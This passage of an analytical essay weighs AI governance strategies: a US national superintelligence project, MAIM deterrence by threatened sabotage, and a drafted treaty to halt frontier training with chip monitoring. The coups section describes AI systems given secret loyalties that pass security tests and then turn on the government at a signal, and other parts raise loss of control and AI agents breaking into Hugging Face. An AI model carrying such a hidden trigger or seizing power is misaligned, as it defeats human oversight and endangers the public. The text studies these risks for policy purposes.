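Supporters think a large enough lead would discourage an attack. In Aschenbrenner's account, once it is clear that the United States will win, it offers China a deal. The United States promises not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China accepts limits on its own AI because its leaders know they can't win.

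Aschenbrenner himself supplies much of the case against this. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least initially, because countries that are behind will have to act before the leader's advantage becomes permanent.

A simple model shows where the two arguments part. Let the rival's present position be worth 1 to it, and permanent defeat 0. A strike succeeds with probability *s* and preserves the present position. If the strike fails, the rival ends up at −*c*, worse off than if it had simply lost the race. If it waits, it gets a deal worth *d*, provided the United States keeps its word, which the rival believes will happen with probability *t*. A broken promise leaves it with 0. Striking is then the better choice when

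*s* − (1 − *s*)*c* > *td*.

Suppose *s* and *c* are both 0.5 and *d* is 0.8, so that striking is worth 0.25. A rival that sees a 20 per cent chance of the United States keeping its promise expects 0.16 from waiting, so it strikes. If it puts the chance at 60 per cent, it expects 0.48 and waits. If nuclear retaliation for a failed strike raised *c* to 2, striking would be worth −0.5, and even a rival with no trust in the promise would wait.

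American strength lowers *s* and raises *c*, as supporters say. But it may also lower *t*, because a country that can destroy its rival's deterrent can break a promise without punishment. Fear of retaliation may well prevent an open attack on American soil, but it is less likely to prevent covert sabotage, which has milder consequences if it fails.

The terms of the deal matter too. Amodei's coalition would isolate its adversaries and promote democracy, and he hopes for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War. China's leaders could reasonably expect to lose power under that arrangement even if they cooperated. Aschenbrenner would leave them in charge of their own country, which makes his offer more attractive. But he would make it only once American victory was clear, when China would have very little time to find out whether it was sincere.

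### Whether a lead buys time for safety

On loss of control, supporters argue that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down. Aschenbrenner argues that with a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through an intelligence explosion for fear of China's. If the lead were two years, it could stop for six months to check that its systems were safe, or move a large part of its compute to alignment research.

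Barnett and Scher reply that racing uses up the time that the lead is supposed to provide. Developers have to move slowly to notice and solve problems, so developers in a hurry will solve only the easiest ones. If alignment needs decades of research, two years won't be enough. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, and says it is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

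Much of this depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it needs six months of extra work, a two-year lead would be extremely valuable, but officials might not use the lead for that work. They would not know exactly how long it was, and if intelligence estimates ranged from 3 to 24 months, a president who feared defeat would plan for 3. A public crash programme would also give China a reason to speed up, which would shorten the lead.

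The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It began largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project did not slow down. By then it had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan, and an AI project would probably acquire others too.

Centralisation would make American frontier development easier to stop in one respect, because a single order could halt it if it all took place in one organisation. Barnett and Scher want any such project to have a safety plan that would either produce aligned AI or reveal in time that the work was too dangerous. In the second case, the project could turn to building the technology for an international halt. Leaders would need to agree on the warning signs in advance, because stopping might mean giving up the source of their own power.

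### Turning a lead into lasting advantage

If the United States reaches superintelligence first and keeps it under control, it still has to convert better AI into power over other countries. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into that time.

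But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably destroy a nuclear deterrent before anyone used it, for instance by sabotaging it with swarms of tiny drones. Amodei thinks AI might also manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or blind the satellites that detect launches, but he acknowledges that none of this may be feasible. If the deterrent survived, the United States would be far richer than its rivals but still unable to dictate to them.

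Barnett and Scher also note that the measures needed to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere might be too invasive for a democracy to accept. They suggest that a national project could reduce its risks by aiming at one specific advantage instead of superintelligence. For example, AI systems that could take over ordinary jobs might give the United States a huge economic lead without becoming any more capable.

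MIRI doubts that even a complete victory would last, because the models would eventually hold the power. Someone who expects the project to produce obedient systems has no reason to accept this argument, but must still worry about whom the systems obey.

### One project or several

A single guarded project lowers the risk of misuse because terrorists can't download, rent or easily steal its models. But everyone else lacks access too, which raises the risk of lock-in because the few people who control the project decide what others may do with AI.

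In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found it very unclear whether centralising Western development would be good or bad overall, but guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They recommended making either arrangement safer instead of pushing for a single project.

The effect on speed is also uncertain. Pooling all the chips would allow larger training runs, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might try fewer ideas. A slower project would be more likely to lose a race, but it would have more time to prepare for problems.

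Fewer projects also mean fewer chances to build something uncontrollable. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23 per cent. Replacing them with one equally careful project would cut this to 5 per cent. But if the pressure of a national race raised that project's risk to 23 per cent, the change would not reduce the overall risk.

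Aschenbrenner argues that leaving AI to private companies doesn't protect against tyranny. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and wouldn't need the staff to cooperate because AI would be doing most of their work. He is right about this danger, but a president in charge of the same systems wouldn't need the staff to cooperate either, and would already command the army.

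Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. If the US project were first, other countries would then live under rules written for an American research programme.

### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. The first is to replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems, as in Finnveden's earlier account of lock-in.

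The second is to give AI systems a secret loyalty. The leaders of a project might build military robots that passed every security test and then turned on the government when they received a signal. The third is exclusive access. With AI that nobody else had, a few insiders could design weapons, plan strategy, hack opponents and persuade the public until they were strong enough to take over.

A single secret project makes all three easier because it may be the army's only supplier of advanced AI, few outsiders can inspect its work, and hardly anyone can use its most capable models.

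Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose audits for secret loyalties and rules against using AI to seize power. The rules should bind heads of state as well as employees. They also want several institutions to have access to the best systems, so that the people overseeing the project have AI as good as the project's own, and they recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. A national project could adopt most of these measures, but if it had absorbed every frontier developer, there would be no independent suppliers to buy from.

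Aschenbrenner puts more trust in existing institutions. He observes that the US military could already seize power, but that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have so far prevented it. He would add Senate confirmation for the project's senior officials and keep Congress informed, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret even from the vice president. Allied governments with a share in the work would provide a further check.

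But generals can refuse an order only if it has to pass through them. Amodei's main fear about military AI is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such systems directly. He also wants new laws against domestic surveillance. He notes that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in a public place, and that AI could turn the recordings into a picture of each citizen's loyalty.

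*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recommends controls analogous to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. This is a strange model for that purpose, because in the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The system is good at preventing a rogue officer from launching a missile but does much less to restrain the president.

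Good safeguards would still improve the regime's prospects. On the invented numbers used earlier, a national project has a 34 per cent chance of avoiding all four catastrophes. Reducing the risk of lock-in from high to mid would raise this to 43 per cent. If the project also had a long lead and used enough of it on safety to reduce the risk of loss of control to mid as well, the figure would be 56 per cent, the same as for sabotage. War would then be the largest risk, and domestic safeguards do little to reassure a foreign rival.

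### American steps towards centralisation

By December 2026 the US government had taken several steps that resemble parts of this plan. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data in one platform for AI research. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science in fields such as energy and biotechnology. It does not put frontier developers under government control or aim at a decisive strategic advantage.

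The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, has a more competitive purpose. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He argued that being first would make the dangers easier to deal with, which is close to Aschenbrenner's reasoning.

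The force's duties are much more modest. Under its charter, it must review how the government learns of AI breaches and recommend better responses under existing legal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. These duties do not include directing a company's training runs, and the White House accord likewise left development with the companies.

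Export controls on chips are the closest match to the plan, because they are meant to hold China back. They would also help to enforce an international halt, so adopting them does not commit a government to a race. American policy on them has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government determined to win a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to allow such sales, which help its rival compete. Amodei compares them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. By late 2026, leaders of both parties in the House were backing tighter limits.

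Aschenbrenner's forecast still has until 2028 to come true, and the president may already have the legal power to start a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how he could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the supply of essential goods and make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. If the government claimed most of the country's advanced chips this way, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the AI companies would still be privately owned. Such an order would be a much clearer sign of a national project than another task force.

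## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If the president claimed most of America's advanced chips for a national project, China might try to sabotage the project before it finished. Under a policy of deterrence, the great powers would threaten such sabotage in advance, hoping to stop anyone from trying to reach superintelligence alone.

The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any country that started a nuclear war could expect to be destroyed.

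### Why a state would disrupt a rival

A rival's superintelligence project threatens other governments whether the rival gains dominance or loses control of the system. Those governments can therefore support deterrence without first agreeing on how hard alignment is. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that promises would not remove their fear. Russia, for example, would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

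They also argue that governments have the means to act. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground. Most developers have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research.

A state would respond in stages, beginning with covert interference, moving on to open cyberattacks, and striking data centres only as a last resort. Beyond that, it might threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker show that it is serious.

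*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with two other policies, which Michael Mazarr describes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and other AI capabilities from spreading uncontrolled, and competitiveness means making sure that other countries don't reach superintelligence first. Nonproliferation fits well with deterrence, because a state with fewer capable rivals has fewer projects to watch. Competitiveness fits less well, because a country that invests heavily in staying ahead may look to its rival as if it is seeking dominance.

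MAIM is partly a forecast that states will behave this way and partly a proposal that they should. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, breaks the forecast into three steps, with the United States racing and China trying to stop it. Delaney thought it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he saw a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's personal estimates, but a one in four chance is high enough for defence ministries to plan for.

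### Detecting and stopping a project in time

For deterrence to work, a state must be able to find a forbidden project and disrupt it before it succeeds. Breakout time is how long the project needs to reach the forbidden capability after it starts breaking the rules. The threat is stable only if

time to detect + time to disrupt < breakout time.

Suppose a government's spies need 4 months to detect a project and the government needs another 2 to act. If breakout takes 12 months, the attack comes with 6 months to spare. If breakout takes 3 months, the project finishes a month before the spies notice it, and acting faster after detection would make no difference.

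Automated AI research could shorten breakout time in this way. Hendrycks and his co-authors' main example of an activity worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), objects that this red line comes very late. AI systems that do permitted software work one week might soon be designing a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

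Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires AI progress to be fast enough to give one country a decisive lead, but slow enough for its rival to intervene. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China or the United States would gain such a lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could open a large gap soon after it begins. That is plausible, but the faster the gap opens, the less time a rival has to detect the project and stop it.

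Hidden data centres would increase the other side of the inequality by delaying detection. If a country moved its project to sites its rivals didn't know about and detection took 11 months, the total would rise to 13 months, too long to stop even a 12-month breakout. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see a good deal while frontier training still needs so many chips, but they warn that this could change. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is already harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can show that a building exists, but even developers can't accurately predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a model much more capable after its main training.

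Disruption may also fail to stop a project. Abecassis reports that players in two tabletop exercises commonly had the United States and China secretly sabotage each other's AI work, which slowed development but didn't stop it. He had not yet seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or military strikes halt development in a game, though he admits the sample is small.

Suppose a project needs 12 months of work, and every 6 months a rival's attack destroys 4 months of progress. The project still gains 2 months of progress in each cycle, so it finishes after two years instead of one. The rival could hold it back indefinitely only if each attack destroyed at least as much progress as the project makes between attacks.

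Abecassis would move the red line to an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. A state that objected when construction began, rather than when the AI started doing research, might have years to respond. Factories and data centres are also easier to watch than software. But countries would give up some harmless uses of advanced AI along with the dangerous ones.

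### Secure against terrorists, open to rivals

Barnett and Scher say that under this regime, developers' security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining the models, but weak enough to let other countries see the work and sabotage it.

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe. If an American company locks out Chinese spies, it protects its models from theft, but China can no longer tell whether the company is building a commercial product or helping the US government gain dominance.

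Better security also takes away the mildest forms of disruption. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile strikes, which would be "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers this regime to an American race should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity and want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

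The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent for accepting this kind of vulnerability. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each exposed to the other's nuclear weapons. But a missile shield has only one purpose, while companies need cybersecurity against ordinary criminals as well as foreign governments. A president would also have to persuade voters that American companies should stay vulnerable to Chinese sabotage.

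The gap between the hacking abilities of states and criminal groups may also narrow. No government directed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If similar tools spread, security weak enough for Chinese intelligence to breach may not stop a criminal group either.

### Differences from nuclear deterrence

The Cold War comparison makes MAIM easy to understand, but MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in most of the features that made nuclear deterrence work.

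| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | A nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event | AI takes over research by degrees, so a state can approach the line in small steps |
| Visibility | Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch | Much of the progress is in software, and outsiders have to infer it |
| Credibility | A country that has suffered an attack has an obvious reason to retaliate | A country has to attack first, perhaps against a nuclear power |
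| Damage | Certain to be enormous | Anything from a short delay to years of lost work |

Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither needed to hurry. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ, but think it is a mistake to judge one by the other's standards. MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't require retaliation. They liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them, so the example is weak evidence of whether either would dare to strike the other's data centres.

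They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Similarly, Delaney writes that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down a Russian aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

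Ambiguity seems to work in these cases, but in each the forbidden act is easy to recognise once it happens. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas two governments could look at the same AI laboratory and honestly disagree about whether its research had become fully automated.

Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that a threat can deter even if the victim never learns who carried it out. This is probably true of the decision to start a project, since the developer only needs to expect that somebody will disrupt it. Once an attack has happened, however, uncertainty about its source becomes dangerous. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete by building its own. If Russia did so, the United States could wrongly blame China and retaliate against it.

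### Whether threats would stop a determined rival

Within weeks of MAIM's publication, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that a government loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it. If the two losses are about equal, even a small chance that the programme survives makes it worth continuing.

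The objection is strongest when the rival demands an end to all advanced AI. If the rival objects only to automated research, a country that complies can still sell ordinary AI services and keep the data centres that an attack might destroy. A narrow demand gives a country more reason to comply, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it has complied.

Abecassis explains the difficulty by distinguishing two standard kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades a country that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to make the country worse off even if the project succeeds, for instance by attacking targets unrelated to AI. Strategists usually consider denial more stable. But if sabotage can only delay a project, denial may not discourage a government that expects to gain world dominance or fears that its rival will. The rival would then have to threaten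 punishment, which carries a greater danger of war.

He does see one consideration in MAIM's favour. Governments often dislike large risks, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might put leaders off even if the gamble looked worthwhile on average. Risk aversion would deter leaders less if they thought they were about to lose the race anyway.

Threats of more damaging sabotage also tend to be less credible. Covert interference is a believable threat but may only slow a project down, while strikes on data centres would do more damage but risk retaliation. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is less pessimistic, because AI chips are still concentrated in relatively few places and an attacker might only need to cause a delay.

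Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose slower, safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original promise that no power would dare to attempt a monopoly. It also leaves open what other states should do then, when their remaining options would be the ones most likely to start a war.

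Their reply also presents MAIM as a temporary measure that would hold off superintelligence for some years while states built something easier to verify. If a red line at automated research proved too late, they would accept earlier ones with wider safety margins. This position is quite close to Abecassis's, although he would set the line early enough to prevent advanced AI development altogether.

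Other researchers would abandon threats. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others, so there may never be a single moment that justifies a war. He proposes that China and the United States formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would spread out and protect its data centres, keep its AI competitive and prepare society for AI-related emergencies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, with a strategy meant neither to win the race nor to slow it.

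Mazarr's plan looks safer than MAIM if he is right about the pace, but if he is wrong, both countries will have protected projects that nobody can stop. Loss of control would remain a serious danger under either plan, because developers could keep making their systems more capable.

### Why misuse rates low and war high

The case for Barnett and Scher's "low" rating for misuse is that fewer dangerous models would exist and developers would guard them against theft by terrorists. Great powers would share an interest in this, since a terrorist with a biological weapon threatens all of them. The rating holds only if companies do not release dangerous open-weight models and criminals do not catch up with state hackers.

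The rating for war is "high", and Barnett and Scher list escalation among the regime's drawbacks. Peace would depend on governments correctly judging one another's progress from incomplete intelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoia. Even a small yearly chance of mistaking harmless work for a bid for dominance would add up over time. Most false alarms might lead only to an angry phone call or a minor cyberattack, but a few could escalate further.

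Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even without a doctrine, and that agreed stages of escalation might keep them from starting with a missile strike. This is a good argument for preferring MAIM to an unmanaged race, but it doesn't show that war is unlikely under MAIM. MAIM and the national project both get a "high" for war, so a three-step scale can't show any improvement.

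Deterrence gets a "mid" for loss of control partly because states would threaten projects that could upset the balance of power but let companies go on developing commercial AI. Abecassis notes that frontier models improve across many skills at once. A company that builds a better programming assistant is also likely to build a better AI researcher, even if it has no interest in military dominance. Foreign spies might see an ordinary product until its developer had lost control of it. Fear of sabotage could also drive developers to work in secret, where outside safety researchers can't examine their models. But if threats did slow development, researchers would have more time for alignment.

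Lock-in also gets a "mid". If several powers can each block a bid for dominance, a single global dictatorship becomes less likely. But the regime doesn't prevent a government from using AI to entrench itself at home, and countries that can't carry out sabotage would have little say over what the great powers allow one another to build.

The invented figure of 56 per cent for avoiding all four catastrophes assumes that deterrence holds. If Delaney's 25 per cent were the chance of it holding, and the world had light regulation if it failed, the figure would fall to 44 per cent. An attempt at a halt would then need only about a 9 per cent chance of success to match deterrence. Even 44 per cent may be too high, because Delaney estimated the chance of a delay of six months or more, and a deterrence regime would have to last much longer. A failed attempt at deterrence could also leave two hostile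 powers attacking each other's infrastructure, which is worse than light regulation.

### How monitoring turns threats into an agreement

The most direct way to make the regime safer is to let rivals see more of each other's AI projects. In the example with a three-month breakout, spies took four months to detect the project, which was too late. If inspectors could detect it in two weeks and disruption still took two months, rivals could stop the project in two and a half months, just before the breakout. Inspections would also reduce false alarms, because a government could check a suspicious data centre before deciding whether to attack it.

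Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats of sabotage to lead states towards verification, because a country worried about sabotage has a reason to prove that it is doing nothing forbidden. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests methods such as checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Abecassis sees this as circular, because a state needs a believable threat to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else that the other country values, though the other country would probably regard that as blackmail.

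Ordinary espionage may be a less dangerous way to bring about negotiations. Governments already spy on one another's AI programmes, and even an imperfect view of a few large sites might be enough to start negotiating. China and the United States have agreed to hold talks, and officials could use them to discuss which activities each country would find intolerable. Each might then accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on the other's. Delaney thinks that China would probably accept such a deal if it were frightened enough to attack American data centres, and that the United States would accept a mutual slowdown much more readily than a one-sided surrender.

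Barnett and Scher suggest that credible promises of non-aggression and a share in AI's benefits could help with the transition. Once both countries had accepted limits and inspections, they would effectively have an agreement, even if each kept the ability to disrupt the other's projects as a last resort. Some proposals include that ability in the agreement itself. Under mutually assured compute destruction, for example, each side could destroy the other's AI chips.

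If monitoring lowered the risk of war from high to mid, the regime would avoid all four catastrophes about 71 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent, on the same invented numbers. The improvement would depend on inspectors finding violations early and governments believing their reports. Delaney expects that without such confidence, each side would feel pressure to break the rules before its rival did.

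## An international treaty to halt frontier development

Rivals who accept limits and inspections to restrain each other could go further and agree that nobody may build superintelligence. Barnett and Scher favour this regime, which has two parts. The off switch is the standing ability to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The halt is the decision to use it and keep frontier development stopped for years or decades.

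### The off switch and the halt

A government can want an off switch, meaning the ability to halt frontier development, without wanting to use it. Building one would require governments to know where the chips are, have the legal power to stop a training run, and agree on who gives the order. Someone who expects alignment to be easy might still want an off switch in case terrorists obtain a dangerous model. Since few governments want a halt now, Barnett and Scher mainly ask them to preserve the option of halting later.

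An off switch could have several levels. Governments might, for example, stop only one kind of work or stop everything for a few months. They would also have to decide how much evidence justifies using the switch. A false alarm could interrupt useful work around the world, but leaders who waited for certainty might act too late. Barnett and Scher leave open how to balance these risks.

They expect a halt to begin with a short pause of months or years while governments set up a longer moratorium. The United States might stop first, partly to show other countries that it was serious, but it could not stop alone for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If China stopped too but nobody enforced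 the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, is the most detailed plan for a halt, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Its four authors, all from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, include Barnett and Scher, so the draft shows what the people who rated the halt so highly have in mind. The authors describe its numbers as best guesses.

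### Who would run the agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. It would appoint a Director-General to run a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections, track chips and propose changes to the technical rules. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General could tighten the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

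Only the Council can amend the treaty. Other members may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power lies, and they expect a small Council to adapt faster than a large one. They also expect the two countries to be able to bring in nearly every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions.

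Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it hard for China to accept Taiwan as a member of the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a separate agreement.

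### Limits on training

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers need approval in advance and may use only listed techniques |
| Over 10²⁴ | Ban on training |
| Over 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Ban on further training |

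For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its day, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the maximum below the existing frontier because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before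 training it.

Between 50 and 100 models were already over the ceiling in mid-2025. Many are open-weight models that no government can recall, so the draft instead limits how much further anyone may train them.

People could keep using existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT available when the agreement took effect. The draft encourages specialised work in fields such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The Technical Body could authorise runs above the ceiling for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

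### Finding the chips and watching their use

Governments would have to find the chips to enforce these limits. The draft measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips, though owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

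Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction, since somebody might repair them.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would be impractically slow for a banned training run. At a realistic but optimistic speed, the cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters are much faster but easier to find.

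| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach the banned level | When authorities should have it under monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule follows the danger quite closely, but it depends on governments locating the large clusters before the agreement starts. The treaty's 120-day deadline is also unrealistic for the smallest clusters, because Scher and colleagues themselves expect that finding them will take up to two years.

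An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of such a site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters down to about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. To find these, governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers. Member countries would offer the whistleblowers asylum. Smuggling makes sales records less reliable, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

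After finding the chips, inspectors have to check what they are being used for. Training with 2025 methods requires much more communication between chips than running a finished model. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would let a company run finished models for its customers but not train new ones. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Secure monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but would probably take another two to five years to develop.

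Inspectors could also visit suspicious undeclared sites through challenge inspections. The host country would have to let them in within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 a year. But each inspection needs the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. This is a serious flaw in a treaty meant for countries that do not trust each other. Scher and colleagues propose that both countries run their own intelligence operations alongside the Technical Body, which would share everything it learns with them. A veto would also raise suspicion, but it would not prove a violation.

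### Restrictions on research

Limiting computation is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take only 10²² after a little over four years, so a developer could train it without approval. Models that still required a banned run would also need less computation, making them easier to train in secret. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

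The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training across many scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The Technical Body would sort restricted work into research that governments must monitor and research they must ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

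Verifying limits on research would be harder than counting chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop an idea. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured by how few people lead the field. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps hundreds critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Who leads the field today is also weak evidence of who might make a breakthrough during a halt lasting decades.

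### How a country could break out

Breakout time is as important here as under threatened sabotage, because other countries must find and stop a forbidden project before it succeeds. Training is only one part of a breakout, but its duration is roughly

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r*),

where *C* is the number of operations needed, *N* the number of hidden chips and *r* the operations each performs per second, about 10¹⁵ for an H100 at the speed assumed in the table above.

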